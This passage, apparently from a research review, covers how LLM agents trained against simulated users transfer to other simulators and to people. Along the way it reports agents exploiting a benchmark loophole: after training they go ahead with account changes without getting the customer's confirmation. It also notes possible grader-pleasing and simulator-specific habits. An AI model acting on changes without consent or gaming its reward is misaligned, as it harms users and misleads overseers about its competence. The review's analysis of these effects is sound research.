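Practicing with a narrow set of nearly identical replies would produce the same curves even if the agent had not learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3.2. Comparing conversations from the peak with later ones could show whether the agent came to rely on phrases that work only with that model.

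Some evidence counts against hints as the main explanation. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer. The most common customer error was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. When this happened, the agent's success rate was on average 4 points lower, though its successful runs took about one fewer tool call. Jain and Sandhu did not train any agents, and a 32-billion-parameter model in training might benefit more from early information.

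Zeng and colleagues describe one training run at each temperature. The contrast between the two test customers is good evidence that the low-temperature agent became specialised, but weaker evidence that the temperature caused this, since two runs with identical settings can also end differently. Zeng and colleagues recommend more varied customers, including customers played by different models, but did not test that here.

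### Training with a smaller or a larger customer model

In an exploratory study in *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on retail tasks, once with GPT-OSS-20B as the customer and once with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. They tested each agent with both customers on 34 tasks, in three rounds. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over the three rounds. An epoch is one pass through the training tasks.

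| Test customer | Untrained | Trained with 20B, 4 epochs | Trained with 120B, 4 epochs | Trained with 20B, 8 epochs | Trained with 120B, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.3 ± 7.8 | 41.2 ± 2.9 | 37.3 ± 6.8 | 43.1 ± 4.5 | 46.1 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.2 ± 7.4 | 36.3 ± 9.5 | 45.1 ± 7.4 | 44.1 ± 2.9 | 44.1 ± 5.9 |

After four epochs, each agent outscored the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the 20B customer and 8.8 points with the 120B customer. The 20B-trained agent did worse with the 120B customer than the untrained model did, for a retained gain of about −0.5. The 120B-trained agent's retained gain with the 20B customer was about 0.3.

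After eight epochs, the pattern was gone, and the agent trained with the 120B customer scored 3 points higher than the other agent when tested with the 20B customer. The two agents tied with the 120B customer. The retained gains had risen to 1.0 and 1.4. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the agents first learned habits suited to one customer and later learned skills that worked with both.

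The data are too limited to support that reading. Each score comes from 102 conversations, so the 8.8-point lead is nine conversations and the 3.9-point lead is four. Judging by the spread between rounds, the larger lead has a standard error of about 7 points. That estimate leaves out variation between training runs, because Bao and colleagues trained each agent only once. They conclude that the better training partner depends on the test customer and on when training stops, and they don't claim a stable advantage for either training customer.

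Both customers are also simulated by models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, so agents might transfer between them and still fail with a customer simulated by another company's model.

### How long the agents trained

Both studies show that the result of a transfer test can depend on how long the agent has trained. In LOGIGEN, the low-temperature agent's performance with GPT-4.1 peaked around step 650, and the high-temperature agent overtook it only later. An experimenter who stopped early could have concluded that training with the predictable customer worked better. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the results indicated specialisation after four epochs but not after eight.

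The studies appear to disagree about the direction of the effect, but they trained agents for very different amounts of time. Bao and colleagues ran 40 steps of 16 tasks, with eight conversations per task, or 5,120 conversations in total. LOGIGEN's main runs used batches of 64 tasks with eight conversations each. If the temperature runs did the same, the agent had held about 300,000 conversations by step 600, before its score with GPT-4.1 began to fall. If the 64 refers to conversations instead of tasks, the total was still about 38,000. Bao and colleagues' eight-epoch result therefore cannot rule out a later decline like the one Zeng and colleagues found.

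Only regular tests with a different customer revealed that decline. Neither the training reward nor a test with the training customer would have shown it, and the low-temperature agent kept earning the higher training reward.

### A customer whose words get lost

Replacing one customer model with another changes the customer's vocabulary, patience, accuracy and much else at once. For their main experiment, Bao and colleagues therefore kept GPT-OSS-120B as the customer and varied only how much of what it said reached the agent. Software replaces some sentences in the customer's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. Each sentence has a 0, 20 or 40% chance of being replaced, except in the opening message, which always reaches the agent in full. The customer does not know what the agent missed.

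Suppose a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and asks for a refund to the original card. The agent may receive only the two requests, without the order number, so it has to ask for the number or find it through the customer's account.

Bao and colleagues trained agents at each level of loss and tested them at every level, both on τ²-bench retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, in percent:

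| Test (share of sentences lost) | Untrained | Trained at 0% | Trained at 20% | Trained at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, 0% | 46.7 | 53.9 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| τ²-bench, 20% | 40.5 | 51.0 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| τ²-bench, 40% | 32.0 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| ToolWOZ, 0% | 77.3 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| ToolWOZ, 20% | 72.6 | 80.5 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| ToolWOZ, 40% | 69.0 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 74.8 |

On τ²-bench, the agent trained with a fully audible customer drops 12.7 points, from 53.9% to 41.2%, when 40% of the sentences go missing. Its score falls because the task becomes harder, and its training still transfers fully. The untrained model loses 14.7 points under the same change, and the agent trained under the 40% condition scores only 39.2% there. The first agent's retained gain is about 1.3 on τ²-bench and 1.0 on ToolWOZ.

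Transfer in the opposite direction differed between the two benchmarks. The agent trained at 40% loss had a retained gain of about 1.0 on ToolWOZ when tested with the fully audible customer, but only 0.06 on τ²-bench. Mixing the levels of loss during training, or raising them gradually, did not improve results with the customer at 40% loss by more than the variation between runs.

That variation is large. Three training runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, with the same settings differed by up to 6.1 points on ToolWOZ. On τ²-bench, one trained 2B agent scored 46.1% in its first evaluation and 37.3% in each of the next two, although neither the agent nor the customer had changed. The first result suggested that training with the audible customer was much better, but the advantage disappeared when Bao and colleagues averaged the three evaluations.

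Bao and colleagues added a prompt warning the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete. On ToolWOZ, the agent then asked questions five times as often when a sentence was lost, but its success rate barely changed. On τ²-bench, when an order number or another identifying detail went missing in training, the agent already asked for it 76% of the time and usually got it. The researchers estimate that lost identifiers explain only about 1 of the 12.7 points.

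Bao and colleagues got better results with a different learning method, STAGPO. Before each step, the agent notes what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has already tried. The method then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation, so a useful question can receive more credit than a repeated search in the same conversation. On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences lost, a 4B agent trained this way with the audible customer scored 80.8%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary GRPO.

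STAGPO starts with a warm-up, supervised training on 33 of the model's own conversations, and this may account for nearly all of that 6-point gain, because ordinary GRPO with the same warm-up reached 80.6%. With the 2B model, though, STAGPO still beat GRPO with the warm-up by about 6 points. In both cases the agents had trained only with the audible customer, so a better training procedure improved transfer without any change to the customer.

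### What the agents learned to do

Bao and colleagues also examined how agents on τ²-bench behave when the customer agrees to a change but the "yes" gets lost. The temperature experiment lacks this kind of behavioural evidence. The untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead with the change anyway 18% of the time. After training with the audible customer, it went ahead 78% of the time.

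Training did not discourage agents from skipping confirmation because τ-bench rewards a correct change even if the customer never confirmed it, a loophole that Yao and colleagues conceded. An agent that gets a "yes" in nearly every training conversation has little incentive to keep checking, and testing it with another agreeable simulated customer would not reveal the habit.

Training with lost sentences instead taught the agent to make the customer say more in each turn. When Bao and colleagues tested agents with a fully audible customer, the customer spoke 28.7 sentences per conversation with the agent trained at 40% loss and 19.1 with the agent trained without loss, even though the first agent's conversations did not have more turns. Getting the customer to say more helps somewhat when sentences are lost, but wastes the customer's time when they are not. The result is direct evidence for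 one step in the explanation Zeng and colleagues propose, that an agent rewarded only for the outcome of the task can learn to change how a simulated customer talks.

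## Chat assistants tested across five simulated users and with 283 people

Suh and colleagues trained chat assistants for open-ended requests such as writing, coding and advice, and tested them with people. The two τ²-bench studies used only role-playing simulators as customers and did not test their agents with people. Suh and colleagues also trained one assistant with a learned simulator, a model trained on messages from real users. Language-model graders supply the reward, because the success of an open-ended conversation can't be checked against a database.

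### The simulated users

The tasks come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The research institute Ai2 gathered it by giving people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. For each conversation, a language model summarised what the user wanted, and the summary became the simulator's briefing. Suh and colleagues built four simulators for training, all from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

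- The basic role-player has a prompt telling it to act as a user who makes little effort, starts out vague and sometimes makes mistakes. It writes every message, including the first.
- The role-player with real openings has the same prompt, but the conversation starts with the message that the real user wrote.
- The role-player with personas also starts from the real message. Its prompt describes a character drawn at random, such as an impatient user or one who mistypes about one word in five.
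- The learned simulator starts from the real message too. It has no character description, because it learned how users write from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

Suh and colleagues trained the learned simulator to predict the user's next message from the briefing and the conversation so far. In one training conversation, the user wants a website as a PDF. ChatGPT lists the steps, the user replies "Can you do that for me?", ChatGPT apologises and says it can't, and the user leaves. The model learns to produce both the short follow-up question and a special marker that means the user has left.

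A second learned simulator is used only for testing. It was trained on about 225,000 conversations from a later WildChat release, none of which were in the first simulator's training data.

The assistant is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues trained a separate copy with each of the four simulators and kept everything else the same. They used GRPO with five conversations per task and at most five user messages per conversation. Each run took about 300 steps and 100,000 simulated conversations. Two graders, Mistral-Small-24B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored the assistant's helpfulness.

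Two comparisons are especially easy to interpret because each pair of simulators differs in only one way. The basic role-player and the one with real openings differ in who writes the first message, while the one with real openings and the learned simulator differ in who writes the later messages.

### Scores and retained gains

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulator on tasks held out from training. The table shows average grader scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The columns name the simulator that each assistant trained with:

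| Test simulator | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

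The assistant trained with the basic role-player gains 20.0 points when tested with that role-player and 12.0 points when tested with the learned simulator. The assistant trained with the learned simulator gains 21.6 points when tested with that simulator, so the first assistant's retained gain is 12.0 / 21.6, or about 0.56. When tested with the basic role-player, the assistant trained with the learned simulator gains 20.2 points, slightly more than the 20.0 points from direct training.

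The same calculation for every pair of training simulators gives these retained gains:

| Test simulator | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Role-player with real openings | 0.83 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Role-player with personas | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Learned simulator | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

Testing only with the basic role-player as the user would have hidden the difference between the two assistants. In that test, the assistant trained with that role-player scores 88.5 and the one trained with the learned simulator scores 88.7. With the learned simulator as the user, their scores are almost 10 points apart.

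Suh and colleagues conclude that assistants trained with role-playing simulators fail to generalise to other simulators. This fits the assistant trained with the basic role-player but is too strong for the one trained with personas, which keeps 90% of the available gain with the learned simulator and nearly all of it with the other role-players.

The second learned simulator supports the paper's conclusion better. No assistant was trained with it, so retained gains on it can't be measured directly. If the assistant trained with the first learned simulator is used as the reference instead, the three role-play-trained assistants keep 55%, 63% and 72% of its gain. The lead of learned training over persona training grows from 2.2 points to 6.0.

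Which improvement to the role-player matters also depends on which learned simulator is used for testing. Replacing the invented opening message with a real one adds 5.3 points in tests with the first, more than half of the distance to the assistant trained directly, but only 1.7 points in tests with the second. The confidence intervals, at most 0.4 points either way, reflect only the sampling of test conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator, and Bao and colleagues saw runs with identical settings differ by several points, so the gaps of 2 points could be due to chance, though the gap of 10 points probably is not.

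### Later turns

Much of the drop in scores appears late in a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared, turn by turn, the assistant trained with the learned simulator and the one trained with the role-player that used real openings. When that role-player was the user, both assistants kept their scores as the conversation went on, and the gap between them stayed about the same. When the learned simulator was the user, both assistants' scores fell in later turns, and those of the role-play-trained assistant fell much faster.

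They explain this as compounding error. The assistant wasn't trained on the learned simulator's vaguer follow-ups, and one poor answer leads to a conversation even less like those in training. Some of the decline may also come from which conversations last five turns. The learned simulator can end a conversation once its request has been met, so the longer ones may be more difficult. That would lower both assistants' scores, but it doesn't explain why one falls faster.

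### Why assistant models make poor users

The learned simulator follows a recipe from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which calls such models User Language Models. Developers train assistant models to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with the user, whereas users lead the conversation, type as little as possible, reveal their request in pieces and end abruptly.

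Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM-8b on about 344,000 WildChat conversations and compared it with assistant models that had prompts to act as users. They tested four habits directly, among others:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1, 0 to 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Stays in the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
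| Keeps to its own request (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote the text (%) | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 |

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, although playing the user, offered an answer in about 61% of cases. Another test checks whether the simulated user keeps to its request when the assistant suggests a different subject. For example, after the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", the assistant says that unusual musical instruments are also interesting. GPT-4o accepted such diversions 29% of the time. Being this cooperative suits an assistant, but a simulated user that does it deprives the agent of the practice it needs with less cooperative users.

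The table also shows that larger assistant models were not better overall at simulating users. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 1-billion-parameter version on only one. User models trained from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to be an assistant, predicted real users' messages better than those trained from an assistant model. Suh and colleagues started from an assistant model, so the same method might have produced a better simulator from a base model.

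Newer assistant models still have the problem. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, counted a simulated conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors judged the user's side more likely human than not. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the prompted assistant models, passed in 10.2% of conversations. Two other prompted models revealed 70 to 77% of their request in the opening message, compared with 56% for people. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, found that a model playing a searcher averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real searchers. The blog post on Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a dataset of conversations between people and AI, also lists unusual patience and encyclopedic knowledge as faults of simulated users.

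Learned simulators have a different weakness in that they stray from their briefing. In Gul and colleagues' comparison, the learned simulator from Suh and colleagues passed as natural in 40.9% of conversations but conveyed only 61% of the details in its briefing. Only 14.1% of its conversations were natural, nearly complete, properly ended and free of basic errors such as slipping into the assistant's role.

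This weakness complicates any claim that learned simulators are harder for assistants because they are realistic. In the experiments by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o as the assistant solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics problems when GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. But UserLM-8b left out more of the problem and often added requirements, such as a name for the function. Missing or changed instructions may therefore account for some of the 17-point drop.

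An erratic simulated user seems to do little harm when the goal is to train a chat assistant. The graders judge each reply against the actual conversation, and a user who rambles still gives the assistant practice in following a conversation. On τ-bench, where one wrong detail changes the database, the same user could make a task impossible. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to do poorly there because it learned from short summaries and casual chats rather than pages of instructions.

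### Other graders and larger simulators

The scores in the transfer table are average rewards, apparently from the same two graders used in training. For a more independent measure, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a test of 1,024 tasks built from real conversations. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's latest request and writes one reply, so no simulated user is needed. Each task has a checklist, with items such as whether every tweet stays within a length limit. Three other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decide by majority vote which items the reply satisfies.

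Suh and colleagues also used WildBench to see whether larger simulators train better assistants:

| Training simulator | Model behind it | Checklist items satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1 |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7 |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen3-14B | 57.5 |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen3-32B | 59.2 |
| Learned simulator | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 |
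| Learned simulator | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5 |
| Learned simulator | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8 |

They report a statistically significant improvement from larger simulators trained on human messages, but not from larger assistant models role-playing as users. A larger trained simulator predicts human messages better, whereas a larger assistant model mostly writes more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a person.

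The contrast is less sharp in the individual scores. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters adds 3.3 points with the learned simulator and 1.7 with the role-player, based on one training run each. The firmer result is that training with even the smallest learned simulator, at 7 billion parameters, produced a better assistant than training with a role-player more than four times its size.

The role-players also fall further behind the learned simulator on WildBench than in the transfer table. The assistant trained with personas gained 6.6 points on WildBench, 63% of the 10.4 points gained by the assistant trained with the learned simulator. In the transfer table, the figure was 90% when the learned simulator was the user. When Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training with the basic role-player, real openings and personas produced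 28%, 46% and 60% of the learned simulator's gain, respectively.

A later experiment found a much smaller difference between training with a role-player and training with a learned simulator. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with simulators based on Google's Gemma 3 4B, and scored it on WildBench with a single grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The untrained assistant satisfied 28.8% of checklist items. Training with a role-player that had real openings raised this to 39.8%, and training with a learned simulator raised it to 40.6%. The role-player produced 93% of the learned simulator's gain, compared with 46% for the comparable pair in Suh and colleagues' results.

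The simulators in that experiment were smaller, and the conversations had at most three user messages instead of five. If role-players' problems grow with each turn, as Suh and colleagues found, short conversations would miss most of them. With another model family and another grader, the effect was in the same direction but not of the same size.

### The study with people

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Each participant was assigned a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and chose a subject from a list that included learning a new language as an adult. They wrote to two anonymous assistants at once and saw the replies side by side. Participants picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

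The two assistants came from a set of three: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the learned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair. These are the win rates, with ties counted as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
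| Learned simulator against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Learned simulator against basic role-player | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the basic role-player for about 100,000 simulated conversations produced no improvement that people could detect, but training with the learned simulator produced a moderate one. The estimated win rate of the assistant trained with the learned simulator stayed above 50% at every turn and tended to rise as the conversation went on, which agrees with the turn-by-turn results in simulation.

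In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They liked the other trained assistant for its complete drafts and tidy structure, but often called it stiff and heavy on bullet points. Some voted for the untrained assistant because it got to the point.

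### A gain that graders saw and people did not

When tested with the learned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player kept 56% of the available gain, yet people did not prefer it to the untrained assistant. Chance could account for part of this. The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 8.1 points above an even split with people. If preferences rise in proportion to the scores in the transfer table, the role-play-trained assistant should score 56% of that, or about 4.5 points, for a win rate of 54.5%. This is just inside the confidence interval. Likewise, the assistant trained with the learned simulator should beat the role-play-trained one 53.6% of the time, which is also just inside the interval for that comparison. But both results miss these predictions in the same direction, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

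The graders are a better candidate. They stayed the same across the transfer table, so a habit that they score highly raises the result whichever simulator plays the user. A control experiment in the paper's appendix gives an idea of how much of the gain could come from such habits. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without a simulator. It read real conversations up to a certain point and wrote only the next reply, which the training graders scored.

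The assistant trained without a simulator gained 19.3 points when tested with the basic role-player, almost as much as the 20.0 points gained by the assistant trained with that role-player. It can't have learned any simulator's quirks, so an assistant could achieve nearly the whole gain in the matched test just by learning to write replies the graders liked. Many of those replies were probably better by other standards too. On WildBench, which uses different graders, the assistant trained without a simulator was level with the one trained with the learned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. However, WildBench suits this assistant because it tests single replies, which the assistant was trained to write. Suh and colleagues did not test this assistant with people.

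The assistant trained with the basic role-player, an unrealistic simulated user, did worse than the control assistant, which had no conversation practice. With the learned simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 80.9 respectively.

In the Gemma experiments, changing the grader affected the assistant's WildBench score more than changing the simulator did. When Naous and colleagues replaced their 14-billion-parameter training grader with a 3-billion-parameter one and kept the same role-player, the score fell from 39.8% to 32.5%. Replacing the role-player with a learned simulator changed the score by less than one point.

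The tasks also differed, since WildChat includes code, calculations and factual questions, while the participants only wrote prose. An assistant that had improved mainly at those other tasks would have gained in simulation but not in the study. On WildBench, which covers a similar range to WildChat, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time (interval 52.7 to 58.1%). This small gain is consistent with the human result.

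Of the assistants trained with role-players, people tried only the one trained with the basic role-player, which transferred worst in every simulated test. The study doesn't show how people would have judged the assistant trained with personas, which did nearly as well as the one trained with the learned simulator in most of the transfer tests.

All four training simulators use the same Qwen base model, and the assistant and one of the graders are also Qwen models. The transfer table therefore covers changes in prompts and fine-tuning on human messages, but not a move to another company's model.

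An agent trained with a role-playing simulator can still work with people. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot agent that looks for objects and asks the user when it is unsure which one to fetch. Google's Gemini played the user in training. On 50 tasks, the trained agent succeeded 29 times with Gemini and 27 times with a real person, even though the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and Gemini's averaged 30.2. The extra failures came mainly from answers too short to single out the right object. Without scores for an untrained agent, we cannot tell how much of the gain from training carried over to the person, but the agent clearly still worked with a much terser user. The user in this task only has to identify an object, so a simulator has far less room to differ from a person than it does over five rounds of revising a personal statement.

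## Agents trained with GPT-5.5 or a purpose-built user model and tested with nine others

All the training simulators in Suh and colleagues' experiment came from one model family, so it didn't show how agents perform when the test user comes from another company. At Meta, Phan and colleagues trained the same agent twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the user and once with MIMESIS, a user model they had built. They then tested both agents with nine models that neither had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent had the higher average score with all nine, but over 40% of its lead comes from tasks in which no language model plays a user.

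### The MIMESIS user model

MIMESIS starts from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and is trained in three rounds. In the first, it learns to predict a person's next message, using 21.2 million examples from human conversations with assistants. The second uses ThoughtTrace, 2,155 conversations in which users also reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. MIMESIS learns to write such a thought before each message, and the agent sees only the message.

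The third round is reinforcement learning on 24 kinds of practice task. One kind teaches 13 realistic behaviours that Phan and colleagues found in ThoughtTrace with the help of GPT-5.6. The most common is judging an answer by a standard the user never stated. Others include adding requirements after the agent has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question and contradicting an earlier statement. A third of these practice conversations have no assigned behaviour, so that MIMESIS does not learn to be difficult all the time. GPT-5.5 grades the practice, so MIMESIS is not entirely independent of GPT-5.5, the other training simulator.

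On τ-bench, agent success rates with MIMESIS were closer than those with GPT-5.5 to the rates with human users. The average gap from the human rates, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, was 6.9 percentage points for MIMESIS and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. But MIMESIS can exaggerate a trait. One retail customer, Aarav Anderson, is a private person who shares information only when necessary. The human participant playing him asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 gave them immediately. MIMESIS kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer, so the agent could not verify the customer's identity, which it had to do to complete the task.

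### The eight environments

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built the framework in which both agents trained. It has eight environments:

| Environment | The agent's task | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Find out a traveller's preferences and recommend bookings | 471 |
| Tau | Serve the customers of τ-bench | 165 |
| Search | Answer a question using web searches | 125 |
| Function | Work out a hidden rule for combining numbers | 78 |
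| Turtle | Uncover the hidden twist in a story by asking questions | 48 |
| Persuasion | Talk the user out of an opinion | 42 |
| Telepathy | Guess what the user is thinking of | 41 |
| Intention | Ask for the details missing from a vague request | 40 |

Phan and colleagues trained their agents in the travel, tau, function, turtle and persuasion environments, and used the other three only for testing. In the function environment, a fixed program computes the replies. In the search environment, a language model only grades the final answer.

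Qian and colleagues had already compared two training simulators. In their main experiments, Qwen3-32B played the user in training and GPT-4o did so in testing. One training run needs about 4 million simulated replies, which would have cost too much with GPT-4o. Training raised their 4-billion-parameter agent's average score from 0.29 to 0.53, while GPT-4o as the agent averaged 0.44. They concluded that a cheap simulator can train agents that transfer to a stronger one.

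This evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks because the agents had some exposure to GPT-4o, the test user, before reinforcement learning. They had learned from about 1,000 sample conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user.

Agents that trained with GPT-4o as the user generally scored higher still. Qian and colleagues suggest that using the same simulator in training and testing helped. Since they tested only with GPT-4o, they could not tell whether training with it works better in general or only when the test also uses it.

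### Scores with nine test users

The agent in Phan and colleagues' experiment is Qwen3-8B. Each training run had 100 steps of GRPO, with 64 tasks per step and eight conversations per task, or 51,200 conversations in total. Five of the test users are general-purpose models, and the last four are models that other researchers trained to simulate people:

| Test user | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
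|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19.42 | 26.85 | 31.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.08 | 25.75 | 27.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.47 | 26.53 | 29.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.51 | 26.33 | 30.88 |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.06 | 24.51 | 28.21 |
| Ditto-8B | 19.53 | 27.59 | 29.76 |
| Osim-8B | 19.84 | 25.68 | 29.27 |
| HumanLM-8B | 18.40 | 26.96 | 30.67 |
| Sotopia-7B | 19.12 | 24.72 | 29.00 |

With GPT-5.6 as the test user, training with GPT-5.5 adds 7.4 points and training with MIMESIS adds 11.7. Across the nine test users, the MIMESIS-trained agent scores 1.5 to 4.6 points higher than the GPT-5.5-trained agent, with a mean lead of 3.4.

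Similarity between the training and test users does not explain the lead. The agent trained with the purpose-built user model leads by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, more than its average lead, even though GPT-5.6 is the next version of the other agent's training user, GPT-5.5, from the same company.

Phan and colleagues did not test either agent with GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the simulated user, so nobody can calculate how much of its improvement each agent kept with the nine other user models. The GPT-5.5-trained agent may have lost part of its improvement when the user changed, or it may have learned less during training.

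### Where the lead comes from

The averages in the table match a mean over all 1,010 test tasks, so travel, with almost half of them, has the most weight. The intention environment has only 40 tasks, but it affects the averages more than its share of tasks would because its scores are higher. An agent can earn several rewards in one conversation there, and scores run from about 145 to 210, compared with below 75 in the other environments.

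The function environment contributes 1.1 points of the 3.4-point mean lead, and the search environment contributes 0.4. These two account for about 44% of the lead, although the test user takes no part in the conversation in either. The intention environment contributes 1.1 points, and the remaining five contribute a combined 0.8.

The function environment also shows that winning with all nine test users can mean little. Replacing the user changes nothing there, so the nine scores are repeated measurements of the same ability. The MIMESIS-trained agent solved between 12 and 20 of the 78 tasks and the GPT-5.5-trained agent between 3 and 7, so the first is clearly better at finding number rules. But both agents practised this task with the same program, so the difference must come from their training on other tasks or from chance differences between the two runs.

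The same caution applies to the overall result, because all nine comparisons involve the same two agents. If one training run happened to go well, its agent would probably win with every test user, so nine wins are more likely to occur by chance than they would be in independent comparisons. Phan and colleagues report no repeated agent-training runs that could rule out this explanation.

In the six environments where a language model plays the user, which exclude function and search, the MIMESIS-trained agent still leads the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine test users, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Without the intention environment as well, the GPT-5.5-trained agent is slightly ahead with Ditto-8B and Claude Opus 5, and the two agents tie with Osim-8B.

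Neither agent trained on the intention task, which rewards asking for missing details. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored below the untrained model with seven of the nine test users, while the one trained with MIMESIS scored above it with eight. A user who volunteers everything may give an agent little reason to ask, which could explain the difference, but Phan and colleagues did not test this.

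The learning method mattered almost as much as the simulator. Phan and colleagues also trained an agent with MIMESIS using InfoPO, which gives more credit to turns that produce useful information. This agent averaged 26.7 across the nine test users, compared with 29.5 for the agent trained with MIMESIS using ordinary GRPO and 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. Training with a realistic user therefore does not guarantee a better agent.

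### Persuasion

At the start of each persuasion task, the simulated user strongly agrees with a statement, such as that anti-aging therapies should be available even if they are expensive. The agent argues against it, and after each argument the user reports its position on a seven-point scale. The score is the share of the distance to "strongly disagree" that the user has moved. The test user therefore also determines the reward, which makes these scores hard to compare across users. These are the results, including those of a third agent that trained with MIMESIS and a coaching method described below:

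| Test user | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.54 | 45.24 | 61.90 | 68.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.76 | 38.49 | 42.86 | 28.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.94 | 22.22 | 26.59 | 13.89 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.30 | 8.73 | 13.10 | 9.52 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.40 | 42.46 | 63.49 | 56.75 |
| Osim-8B | 49.60 | 34.92 | 36.11 | 52.38 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.03 | 38.49 | 46.03 | 65.87 |
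| Sotopia-7B | 48.81 | 46.43 | 59.13 | 64.68 |

Training with GPT-5.5 lowered the persuasion score with all eight of these users, even though persuasion was one of the training tasks. Training with MIMESIS raised it with four, left it unchanged with HumanLM-8B, and lowered it with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Osim-8B. The improvement with GPT-5.6, from 57.54 to 61.90, is therefore not typical of the group.

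The GPT-5.5-trained agent may have learned arguments that work only on GPT-5.5. Testing it with GPT-5.5 as the user would show whether its score rose with that user while falling with all the others. Training on five tasks at once may also have improved the other four at the expense of persuasion. The InfoPO agent's result supports this second explanation, since that agent trained with MIMESIS and still scored below the untrained model with seven of the eight users.

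Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, report another case in which training with a role-playing simulator made an agent worse. Their 4-billion-parameter Gemma agent helped a simulated user edit documents, and its score measured how closely the final text matched a target. The agent scored 32.2 before training, 26.1 after training with an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model as the user, and 34.6 after training instead with a fine-tuned version of that model. The fine-tuning conversations came from a larger language model, not people, so the result shows that the choice of simulator matters but is not evidence that human data improves a simulator.

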